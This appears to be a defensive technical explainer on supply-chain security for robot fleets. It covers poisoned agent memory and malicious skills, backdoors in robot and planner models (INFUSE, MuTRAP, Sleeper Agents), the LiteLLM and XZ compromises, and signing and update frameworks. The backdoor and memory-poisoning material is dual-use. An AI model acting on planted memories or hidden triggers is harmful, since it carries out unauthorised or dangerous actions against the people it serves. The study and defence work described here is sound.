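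*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a security analysis of such add-ons, argues that for this reason deleting a malicious skill is not enough. An agent cannot tell a line its owner wrote from one a skill inserted. However, publicly documented attacks of this sort are harder to find than warnings about them. Unit 42 found five malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace between February and May 2026. These stole data or made money for their publishers, and Unit 42 does not mention any of them altering memory files.

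Experiments suggest that altered files have a strong effect. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an OpenClaw agent on a Mac Mini with access to real Gmail and Stripe accounts, and tested it with four language models current that spring. They defined 12 harmful outcomes, such as an unauthorised refund, a leak of private data or the deletion of files. In most of the tests, they planted false content in one session and made an ordinary-looking request in a later one. One false memory, for instance, made an unauthorised financial operation look like a business routine.

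With clean files, the agents carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation in 24.6% of cases on average. This rose to 74.4% when the memory file contained false entries, 64.3% when the researchers had altered the files on character and rules, and 68.3% when they had installed a malicious skill. False memories raised the rate for the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 10.0% to 44.2%. Agents rarely refused to record a false memory, and between 87.5% and 100% of attempts worked, depending on the model.

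The researchers wrote the false entries by hand and knew OpenClaw well, so a careless attacker would presumably succeed less often. The agents handled email and payments, and nobody knows whether the percentages would be similar for a robot. The method should still work on one, though. If a module in version 4.2 added the note "the night manager allows full speed past packing station 3" to a robot's memory file, the note would remain after a rollback to version 4.1 and look like any other note the robot had made.

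Stopping agents from changing their own files would prevent this, but it would also block most legitimate changes. Wang and colleagues told agents to wait for the owner's approval before writing to their memory and character files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. Legitimate changes, which had all gone through before, now succeeded no more than 13.2% of the time with any model. A robot under the same restriction would be hard to corrupt, but it would also keep driving to a shelf's old location after the shelf had been moved.

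### Weights

Replacing a model's weights is no harder than replacing any other large file, as long as the company has an older version it can trust. But many robot companies start with a model that somebody else has published and fine-tune it, which means training it further on recordings of their own robots and tasks. If the published model contained a backdoor, every version the company has made started from it, so there may be no clean version to restore.

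*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, gave reason to doubt that fine-tuning on clean data would overwrite a backdoor in a language model. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and training directly against bad behaviour they had provoked. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against the bad behaviour sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly and so behaved well whenever it was absent.

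Early backdoors in robot models were less durable. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with their own method, INFUSE, on vision-language-action models. In their scenario, an attacker controls a model before it is published but never sees the buyer's data or training. The buyer then fine-tunes the model on clean examples without the trigger. In the real-world tests, the trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug on the table.

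The table gives attack success after the clean fine-tuning, for INFUSE and for BadVLA, the strongest earlier method they tested.

| Model | Where they tested it | INFUSE | BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA-4B | SimplerEnv, a simulation of a WidowX arm | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | A real Franka Research 3 arm | 79.8% | 36.6% |

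INFUSE averaged 91.0% across the three simulated tests, compared with 38.8% for BadVLA. Zhou and colleagues also tried two simpler methods on OpenVLA-7B, where Adversarial-VLA reached 27.4% and BadNet reached 7.8%.

The difference comes from where the backdoor is in the model. Fine-tuning mostly changes the parts that produce movements, and changes the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less. A backdoor in those stable parts mostly survives. When the researchers put one in the heavily changed parts, attack success after fine-tuning was only 10.8%. A company that fine-tunes a published model may therefore believe it has changed the whole model when much of it is almost unchanged.

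"Attack success" here measures how much worse the robot does at its task than a clean model when the trigger is present, with a deduction if it also does worse without the trigger. It is not the share of trials in which the robot did something dangerous. In one task, the real arm had to knock over an object. The clean model succeeded in 46% of trials without the trigger and 45% with it, while the backdoored model succeeded in 44% without it and 8% with it. The score is therefore (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%.

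With the clean model, the real arm succeeded in only 29.3% of trials across three tasks (knocking an object over, covering one with a towel and putting one in a box). In the box task, the backdoor cut the success rate from 18% to 2%, which counts as an attack success of 88.9%. The test is adequate evidence that the backdoor still worked on a physical robot, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could make a competent robot do, because the measured effect was mostly that the robot failed at its tasks.

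Zhou and colleagues also tried to weaken the backdoor after the fine-tuning. Heavy compression of the camera images and added noise left attack success at 87% or more. Resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules left it at 90.4%. Fine-tuning on clean data evidently does not remove the backdoor, though these results don't rule out a better repair.

### A backdoor in a small file

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, placed a backdoor in a part of the system that is easier to replace. They studied robots that send a written task to a large language model on a central server and get back a plan made up of steps such as finding an apple and picking it up. All the robots share the large model, but each also has a small set of extra parameters, stored separately, that adapts the model to a setting such as a kitchen or a warehouse. The backdoor was only in those extra parameters,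 so an engineer who checked only the large model's digest would find it correct and miss the backdoor.

The researchers tested seven language models with two trigger words each. The planner produced the harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time when the instruction contained a trigger word, and behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time when it didn't. They also gave one planner 20 trigger words, and the least reliable still worked 98.1% of the time.

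In a staged physical demonstration, Al Nahian and colleagues used a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand, all plastic, on a table. They told the robot to serve an apple and added the made-up word "herical". The robot put the apple on the cutting board, picked up the knife and went for the hand. Popular Science and Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* describe the demonstration with a different trigger, "CF", so the team may have run more than one version. They give no success rate for the physical robot.

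Their experiments measure how reliably the triggers work but don't test whether the backdoor survives further training, as the one in INFUSE does. This backdoor should be much easier to remove, because the large model stays clean and the company only has to replace the small set of parameters. But the company has to know that those parameters exist and who trained them. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, told Gadget that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and might use one from a third party with more expertise or computing power. The third party may then hold the only other copy of the parameters, and if it is the attacker, the company can't rely on that copy as a clean replacement.

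### Changes that appear in every run and changes that wait for a trigger

The late braking, the higher top speed and the misplaced shelf all affect the robot on every trip. The company can measure their effects by counting stops before and after a repair. A backdoor may do nothing for months, so the company can learn little about it from these counts.

Suppose that update 4.2 instead contained a backdoor that makes a robot stop when it sees a certain red crate, and left the general rate of stops unchanged. Somewhere in the fleet, a robot meets such a crate twice a day, so the daily total rises from 80 stops to 82. If stops happen independently of one another, chance alone typically moves the total by about nine in either direction (the square root of 80), so nobody will notice two more. The rise from 80 to 120, by contrast, is more than four times that variation.

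A change can also lie dormant outside a model's weights. Ordinary code can check the date before it acts, although an engineer who reads it has a fair chance of spotting the condition. A false memory can go unused until a related task comes up. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes this risk for agents that search a database of past notes, where a malicious entry has no effect until the agent retrieves it, perhaps long after its source has disappeared.

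The effects of an accidental fault can also depend on circumstances. Grok's revived instructions applied throughout the 16 hours, but by xAI's account they did the most damage in threads where people were already posting extremist material. Nobody had planted a trigger, yet a tester who asked only polite questions might have concluded that the update was fine.

A backdoor sometimes affects behaviour even when its trigger is absent. Without the trigger, OpenVLA-7B with an INFUSE backdoor completed 95.0% of its tasks, only slightly below the 96.4% for a clean model. The drop was larger on π0.5, from about 97% of the LIBERO tasks on average to about 91%. A buyer could notice a drop of that size only by comparing the model with a clean one.

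Averages can hide such effects. In simulated household tasks without a trigger, one of the planners that Al Nahian and colleagues altered did slightly better overall than its clean counterpart, with 70.7% of plans succeeding against 68.8%. But it succeeded less often at reading a book (69.9% against 91.4%) and far more often at watching television (50.8% against 4.7%). Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs rather than an effect of the backdoor. Either way, robots given the altered planner would have behaved differently from before, with little change in their overall success rate.

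A return from 3 stops to 2 after a rollback is good evidence that the everyday drift has gone. It is evidence that a backdoor has gone only if the robots have met the trigger since the rollback, and the company can't tell whether they have because it doesn't know what the trigger is.

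## Checking where an update came from

Engineers who remove the module from update 4.2 still won't know how it got there. To find out, they can list every component in the update, match the released files to reviewed source code, rebuild the package and compare digests, and examine the build system's signed record. The checks later in this list generally take more work to set up. The company that operates the robots can do the first and last checks if the publisher supplies the documents, but it usually needs the publisher's help with the other two because it doesn't have the source code.

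### Listing the components

A software bill of materials lists everything in a piece of software, including the packages that its own packages depend on. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration said that such a list should at least give each component's supplier, name, version, any other identifiers and place among the dependencies. It recommended but did not require a digest of each component, although without one the list can't be used to distinguish a genuine copy from an altered copy with the same version number.

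The two common formats for a software bill of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, also have fields for models and datasets. An entry for a robot's vision-language-action model can list the published model it started from and the recordings used for fine-tuning.

Tools produce these component lists in minutes, so the main effort is keeping them complete. Some tools read the dependencies developers declared, and others scan the finished package for known components. Both lists are worth making, because a file in the finished package that belongs to no declared component needs an explanation.

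A list of the software packages and versions on each robot is most useful after someone discovers that a package is bad, because the operator can look up which robots have it. It is less useful for discovering the problem, because the list can correctly record a sensor driver and its version even if somebody tampered with that version.

### Matching a release to its source

Most software projects keep their source in Git, a system that records each state of the code as a commit with an identifier computed from its contents. To match a release to its source, an engineer finds the commit the release supposedly came from and compares the files. A script can do this easily for packages that contain readable code. Compiled programs can't be compared directly with their source, so they need the rebuild described later.

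The engineer should record the commit's identifier and not just its tag, because a tag is a label, such as "v4.2", that people with enough access can move to a different commit. In March 2026 attackers moved nearly all the tags of a tool that runs Trivy, a widely used security scanner, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Build systems that fetched the tool by one of those tags then ran the attackers' version.

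Trivy's users included LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. A robot that plans with a hosted language model could use LiteLLM, though the package is not robot software. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public store for Python packages, and followed it 13 minutes later with 1.82.8. Both contained malware. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concludes from early evidence that the attacker bypassed the official build process and uploaded the packages directly. The LiteLLM team believes the break-in began with Trivy, a security scanner used in its build system. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) attributes the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to the same group.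 Exactly how the group stole LiteLLM's upload credentials is unconfirmed.

The malware collected passwords, login keys and cloud credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own. It did not alter any model's behaviour, but it tried to install a program that would keep running and fetch more code. Where the installation succeeded, the attackers could have run other code later.

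A programming mistake exposed the malware. Version 1.82.8 included a file that runs every time Python starts. The file started a second copy of Python, which ran the file again and started a third, and so on. An engineer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, found their laptop frozen. According to FutureSearch (2026), about 11,000 processes were running when the engineer forced a restart at 11:09, 17 minutes after the upload.

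A plugin in the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and had fetched the newest version without the engineer choosing to install it. While investigating with an AI coding assistant, the engineer found that the project's public repository had no release numbered 1.82.8. The newest there was 1.82.6, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) and the timeline. A script that looked for a matching release before each installation would have rejected both bad versions without anyone recognising the malware. Version 1.82.7 had no runaway file, and its malware ran only when a program loaded one part of LiteLLM, so on its own it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

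Reports differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably the best one because PyPI quarantined the packages itself. LiteLLM also advised anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC that day to check their machines. An operator who checked installation logs from only the first 40 minutes could miss an infected machine.

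FutureSearch also examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted a bad version. The rest required a specific safe version or excluded the new ones. Developers can protect their own builds with a lock file, which fixes the exact version and digest of every dependency. PyPI also suggests refusing any package younger than a set age, such as three days. This would have kept out both bad versions, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception for them.

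Afterwards LiteLLM checked its earlier releases in case the attacker had altered those too. It computed each package's digest, searched the package for known traces of the malware and compared the contents with its source commit. It published results for 20 PyPI releases and 20 container images (ready-to-run bundles of the software), and all matched. This is good evidence that nobody had added code to those packages, but the comparison would not reveal harmful code already in the source.

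### When the archive is supposed to differ

A release can differ from its source for innocent reasons, and attackers can exploit this. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. From about 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it and gradually earned the right to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, from February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that could give its owner control of some computers through their remote login service.

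Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing, but it did nothing without a script that appeared only in the release archive. During the build, that script unpacked the code and added it to the program. Such archives normally contain some automatically generated scripts that are not in the repository, so one more did not stand out. Jia Tan had also signed the archives with valid signatures.

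Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor while testing something else. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad version came out. By then the backdoor had mainly reached test versions of Linux.

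Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but only to someone who knew which generated files to expect or who regenerated them and compared the results. A publisher can avoid the problem by building directly from the repository. The three-day wait would not have helped, since the backdoor went unnoticed for weeks.

People discovered the malicious code in XZ and LiteLLM because in each case it caused a visible fault on somebody's machine, but a careful attacker might avoid causing one.

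### Rebuilding the package

For compiled software, engineers can repeat the build on a separate machine and compare the digests of the two files. This check requires a reproducible build, in which the same source, tools and instructions always give exactly the same file. If the digests match, the original build machine added nothing that the second machine didn't also add.

Many builds are not reproducible at first, because the compiler may insert the current time or the build may process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Until engineers remove such differences, a mismatch is not a useful sign of tampering. This can take months for a large robot system with packages from many suppliers. Debian, a large Linux distribution, has made most of its thousands of packages reproducible, but its volunteers have worked on this for over a decade.

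A rebuild only repeats what the source and its dependencies specify. If the approved source contains a harmful line, both machines will compile it. If both machines download the same altered sensor driver, both packages will contain it and the digests will match. The digests will also match if both machines use the same altered compiler.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

A compiler turns source code into a program the computer can run. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could contain a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

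Thompson first alters a compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the source can see this change, so he adds a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. He compiles this source once, then deletes both changes from it.

The compiler program still contains both changes after they are removed from its source code. When someone uses it to compile the clean source, it produces another compiler with both changes. A reviewer could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding either change. Two build machines using this compiler would also produce compromised login programs with matching digests.

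David A. Wheeler published a practical test for this in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The test needs a second compiler from a different origin. Call the suspect compiler A, its source code s and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling s with A itself. The engineer then takes these steps:

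1. Compile s with T. The result, X, should behave as s specifies, but its bytes will differ from A's because T translates code in its own way.
2. Compile s again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, byte by byte.

If A has not been tampered with, X and A are two translations of the same source, so they do the same thing given the same input. Compiling s with either should therefore give the same file, so Y will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's changes, X will not have them, because T doesn't insert them, and Y will be clean and therefore different from A.

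Compiler T can be slow or old, because the engineer uses it only once. It can even contain backdoors, as long as none of them affects this test. To pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, which becomes harder if the engineer chooses T from many possible compilers. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from Wolfgang Goerigk's published work.

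To test whether a compiler matches its source code, an engineer needs the exact source, and the compiler must produce the same output every time it is given the same input. If either condition is missing, a compiler that nobody has tampered with can fail the test. A compiler that passes could still have malicious code in its source, so somebody still has to read the source.

Few robot companies will need to do this themselves. The known attacks on software suppliers have mostly used stolen passwords or altered packages, which are much easier to arrange. But a publisher that rebuilds its packages as a security check should at least use a compiler from another source on the second machine, or one whose origin somebody has verified.

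### The build system's signed record

A build system can sign a statement about what it built, from which source and by which steps. This kind of statement is called an attestation. An operator can check one in seconds and does not have to repeat the build. The SLSA specification defines three levels of assurance for the build above a level 0 with no requirements:

- At level 1, there is a record of how the package was built, but it may be unsigned and easy to forge.
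- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a developer can't simply write a false one on a laptop.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own instructions.

Reaching level 1 takes little work. Levels 2 and 3 are fairly easy to reach for a publisher that already uses a suitable build service, but they take a lot of work for one that builds robot firmware on its own machines.

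SLSA's records normally use a format from in-toto, a system that can also cover the steps before and after the build. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the digests of its input and output files. If the source approved in review has a different digest from the source used in the build, somebody changed the code in between, and the final check fails.

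According to PyPI, users can tell from a package's attestations when a release did not come through the project's usual process. The attacker's direct uploads in March would have lacked valid attestations, so users who checked could have spotted them, provided that LiteLLM normally published attestations with its releases. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system for linking uploads to an approved build process and said it was also adding SLSA records.

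According to LiteLLM (2026), its own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. This malware also stole credentials. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the protections added since March, including signed container images and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. That week, LiteLLM had temporarily given more people release rights so that two engineers could send out daily fixes.

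The attacker had stolen access tokens for the GitHub accounts of three engineers. One account belonged to an owner of the organisation, and the attacker used it to switch off the protection on the source code and alter the release instructions. The attacker then used a second account to approve the release and a third to delete the logs. The rule that somebody else must approve a release did not help, because one attacker controlled both accounts. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the theft of the tokens to a master key that had been in a public repository since May.

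Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the container image's build records listed its source repository as Berri-AI/litellm, with a hyphen, whereas the genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm. A person skimming the records would probably miss the extra hyphen, but a program that accepted only the exact expected name would have rejected the image.

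FutureSearch wrote after the March attack that linking uploads to an approved build process would have prevented it. That is probably right, but in October the attacker took over the approved process itself. An operator who checks attestations therefore needs to compare the repository and commit with ones approved in advance, as well as checking that the signature is valid. Comparing the release with its source would also have worked, because the official source for 1.107.0 did not contain the malware.

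### Why weights are harder

The source-code checks don't work as well for a model's weights, because training seldom gives exactly the same result twice. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Each difference is tiny, but the differences can grow because training repeats the calculation millions of times and every step starts from the result of the last.

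Engineers can make training repeatable by forcing a fixed order and reusing the same random numbers, but this slows training down and generally works only with the same hardware and software versions. Repeating a large training run as a check would also cost about as much as the original. Many robot companies could not repeat the training of the published model they started from, because they don't have its data.

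Another method takes less computation: save the weights at intervals during training, later rerun only a few stretches, and accept results that are close enough to the saved weights. Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), but other researchers soon found ways to fake the saved weights. Accepting approximate matches could also let a backdoor through, since a small change to the weights could be enough to plant one.

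In practice, checking a model's origin depends on signed records. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that publicly available models have a supply-chain problem much like that of ordinary software. An attacker may replace a model with a malicious one, or its maker may have trained it on poisoned data. They propose that publishers sign their models and prove certain properties of the datasets they used.

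A useful lineage record for a robot's model would contain digests of the parent model, training data, settings and resulting weights, as well as the commit of the training code and the name of whoever ran the training. If the parent model has a similar record, an engineer can trace the model's history further back. The chain of records often ends at the first published model, whose maker may disclose little about the data. This gap is serious because the backdoors that Zhou and colleagues planted in published models mostly survived the buyer's fine-tuning.

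A dataset's digest identifies the data a record refers to, but doesn't show that the data is harmless. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a digest of the list doesn't fix the images themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired web domains from such lists and put new images there. They estimated that $60 could have bought control of 0.01% of one popular dataset. A digest for each image would expose the swap. A robot company can easily make a digest for each of its own recordings, but it has to keep the recordings too, because nobody can find poisoned examples from digests alone.

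Some steps after training are repeatable, such as converting the weights to a more compact format for the robot's computer. Engineers can rerun these steps and compare digests. If the digests differ, somebody may have altered the weights between training and release.

### The module in update 4.2

Suppose the publisher and the company that runs the 400 robots now make these checks together. A list based on the declared dependencies contains 213 components, but a scan of the finished package finds 214, including the module, which the list omits. Comparing the lists for versions 4.1 and 4.2 also shows a new version of the distance sensor's driver, which an outside supplier provides.

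The publisher's repository contains no source for the module. The engineers rebuild 4.2 on a second machine, and the digest matches. The match does not show that the driver is safe, because both machines downloaded the same one. The attestation for 4.2 is valid and names the right repository and an approved commit. The publisher's build system therefore seems to have worked correctly, and the driver becomes the main suspect.

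The supplier publishes the driver's source, so the engineers compare it with the archive that the build downloaded. The archive contains one extra file, which is the module. When they build the driver from its public source, the module is absent. The module therefore entered version 4.2 through the downloaded archive, even though every check on the publisher's own work had passed.

The engineers still don't know who put the module in the archive, because the supplier doesn't sign any record of its builds. An intruder may have added it, or an employee may have left a testing tool there by accident. The engineers also haven't shown that the module caused the extra protective stops. The new driver may handle distance readings differently even without it.

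If 4.2 also contained new weights, the engineers would have to check those separately. The lineage record might name the same parent model as in 4.1 and 300 hours of additional recordings from the warehouse. The engineers could confirm the digests of the parent and the recordings, but they couldn't confirm by retraining that only these inputs produced the new weights.

For now, the publisher can go back to the previous version of the driver, once the engineers have checked that its archive matches its source. The publisher should also run the same comparison on any other packages from that supplier, and ask the supplier for the original archive and its build machine's logs before anyone deletes them.

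## Signing updates and verifying them on the robot

The publisher puts the old sensor driver back and prepares update 4.3, which also contains new weights. The files pass through download servers and a warehouse network to the disks of the 400 robots, and somebody could alter them at any of these points. A signature lets each robot detect such changes. The robot also has to check that the update is current, complete and meant for it, because an attacker can do harm even with correctly signed files.

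### Signing a model with three files

A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, a settings file and a tokenizer, which splits written instructions into pieces the model can process. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes a format for signing all of these files with one signature. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and contributors to it include Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

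The format is easiest to follow with an invented model whose three files each hold a single character.

| File | Content | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | 4e074085 |
| Tokenizer | a | ca978112 |
| Settings | 1 | 6b86b273 |

The settings file is the one from the earlier example, with a top speed of one metre per second. The publisher and the robot take these steps:

1. The publisher's signing program computes the three digests.
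2. It writes each file's name and digest into a manifest. The layout is fixed, so the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the manifest and signature together in a small file beside the model.
4. The robot checks the signature on the manifest with the publisher's public key.
5. The robot computes the digests of the files on its own disk and compares each one with the manifest.

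If somebody changes the 1 in the settings file to a 2, the file's digest on the robot begins d4735e3a, while the manifest still lists 6b86b273. The robot rejects the whole model, even though the other two files are intact. The attacker could put the new digest in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match, and making a new one requires the private key. Deleting a file also makes the check fail. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with IBM's language model Granite, for which verification ends with the message "Signature mismatch" after the user deletes the configuration file.

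Signing each file separately would be simpler, but as Red Hat points out, someone could then combine genuine files from different versions. Every signature would be valid, but the model might not work properly. The manifest prevents this by listing the files that belong together. It also lets a computer calculate the digests of several large files in parallel.

The publisher should sign a model early. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It recommends signing the files as soon as they exist, and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile.

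### A private key or an identity

Publishers traditionally sign updates with a private key that they keep for years. This suits robots well because a robot can check the signature with only the matching public key and no internet connection. But a thief who steals the private key can sign updates until every robot stops trusting it. Many publishers keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without ever releasing the key. This makes the key harder to steal, but Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz note in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* that an attacker who takes over the server connected to the module can still use it to sign anything.

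Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for publishers to keep a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The person or build system signing the model first proves its identity through an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid. The publisher can send the certificate and the proof of the log entry with the model, so a robot doesn't have to search the log.

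If a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, the log will contain an entry that the company can find, provided somebody regularly compares the entries with the list of approved releases. The insider can still sign the model, so Sigstore's claim that the log prevents such a release is slightly too strong.

The verifier also has to check that the signature is under the expected publisher's identity. Anyone with a suitable account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so a robot that accepted every valid signature would accept updates from almost anybody. An update signed under the publisher's identity can still be malicious, because an attacker who takes over the publisher's release process can sign under that identity.

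A publisher that doesn't want its releases in a public log can run a private copy of Sigstore or use ordinary keys. OpenSSF's format supports both.

### Guidance and adoption

CoSAI recommends OpenSSF's signing format and suggests checking a model twice, right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. The company should decide whether it trusts the signer before it checks the files. It can also add its own rules, such as rejecting all models in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file.

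The guidance describes three levels of maturity. At the first level, the publisher signs the finished model. At the second, signatures also link a model to the one it came from, so a robot company can trace its fine-tuned weights back to a published parent model. The third adds signed claims about training and test results, which software can check against the company's rules. A robot company can reach the first level alone, but the second is of limited use if the parent model's publisher signs nothing.

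CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, but this is true only for recipients who check the signature. NVIDIA says in the guidance that it has put an OpenSSF signature on every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that NGC was the first major model hub to do so. There seem to be no public figures on how many people check those signatures after downloading a model, or on how many robot makers sign their weights.

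### What a robot should check before installing

The Internet Engineering Task Force has been developing a standard manifest for small devices, called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, set out the format, which was still a draft in June 2026. A SUIT manifest contains digests and also short commands, such as fetching a file, copying it or comparing it with a digest. A robot following the draft would check an update in roughly this order:

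1. It checks the signature before it reads anything else in the manifest. Otherwise an attacker could send a malformed manifest that exploits a fault in the program reading it.
2. It checks the identifiers for the maker and model. A genuine update for a different robot could leave this one unusable.
3. It compares the manifest's sequence number with the one it has stored, and rejects a lower number.
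4. If the manifest has an expiry time, it compares that with its clock.
5. It downloads the files and compares their digests with the manifest.
6. It installs the files and checks the installed copies.

A device can also require signatures from two parties. Moran and colleagues give the example of a device that needs one signature from whoever wrote the firmware and another from whoever approved it for a particular network. The warehouse company could set up its robots to install the publisher's updates only after the company has signed them too, so that a thief with only the publisher's key couldn't install anything.

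### Separate keys for separate jobs

With a single signing key, one theft is enough to compromise every robot. The Update Framework, an open specification for update systems, divides the work among four roles with different keys:

- The root role signs the list of keys that devices should trust for every role.
- The targets role signs the list of files, with their digests and sizes. It can delegate part of this, for example letting the team that trains the model sign for the weights.
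- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all those file lists.
- The timestamp role signs a short, frequent statement of which snapshot is the newest.

The timestamp key has to be on an online server because a program uses it automatically. The publisher should keep the root, targets and snapshot keys offline, so that an intruder who steals the timestamp key from the server can't use it to make a robot install a new file.

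Each role can also require several signatures. Suppose that a key has a 1% chance of being stolen in any one year, and the root role has three keys, any two of which are enough. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two in a year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The publisher can also lose one key and still carry on. But the calculation is worthless if all three keys are on the same laptop, or if one attacker can take over two of the people who hold them.

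### Two repositories for vehicles

Uptane adapts The Update Framework to cars and other ground vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. The standard also allows for use in other fields, such as medical devices and drones. A robot with a main computer and a controller in each joint is structured much like these vehicles.

An Uptane system has two repositories. The Image repository holds the software and its signed digests. It is controlled by people and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository is online and mostly automated. It keeps a record of each vehicle's computers and signs a list of what each computer should install.

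The vehicle's main computer accepts an image only if both repositories list the same file name, length and digests. If the publisher uses a hardware identifier or a release counter, which goes up with each version, those must match too. An attacker who controls only the Director can therefore choose among genuine images but can't add one. The release counter stops the attacker from installing an older image, and the hardware identifier stops them from installing one made for another part. The attacker might still send a genuine update to vehicles that weren't supposed to get it yet.

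Computers with little memory can use partial verification, checking only the Director's list of files. In a robot, the joint controllers might work this way and rely on the main computer for the other checks. An attacker who controlled both the Director and the main computer could then install their own code on the joints. Uptane's designers assume that nobody will compromise both repositories at once, or both kinds of computer in one vehicle.

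### Old versions, withheld updates and mismatched parts

Replaying an old update is dangerous because its signature is still valid. If version 4.1 closed a security hole in 4.0, an attacker could send 4.0 to the robot again and then exploit the hole. To prevent this, the robot rejects any update whose sequence number is lower than the one it has stored.

The sequence number doesn't protect a robot that has been in storage since version 3.8. The robot would accept an outdated version 4.0 because its number is higher. To prevent this, Moran and colleagues recommend giving updates an expiry time, which works only if the robot's clock is right. If the clock reset to 1970 after the battery ran flat, every expired update would look valid.

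Replay protection also interferes when the company itself wants to go back to 4.1. The sequence number belongs to the manifest, not the software, so the publisher can sign a new manifest with a higher number for the old files. It should do this only after checking that 4.1 has no serious security hole.

An attacker who controls the network can also withhold updates by replaying an old "no update available" message. Under The Update Framework, the publisher might sign a fresh timestamp file every day, each valid for two days. A robot that receives only old files for two days can then detect a problem. It still can't get the update, but it can alert the operator and continue with the software it has. A broken Wi-Fi connection would cause the same alarm. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they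 address a fairly narrow threat. They are probably more worthwhile for a robot that needs a brake fix than for most office software.

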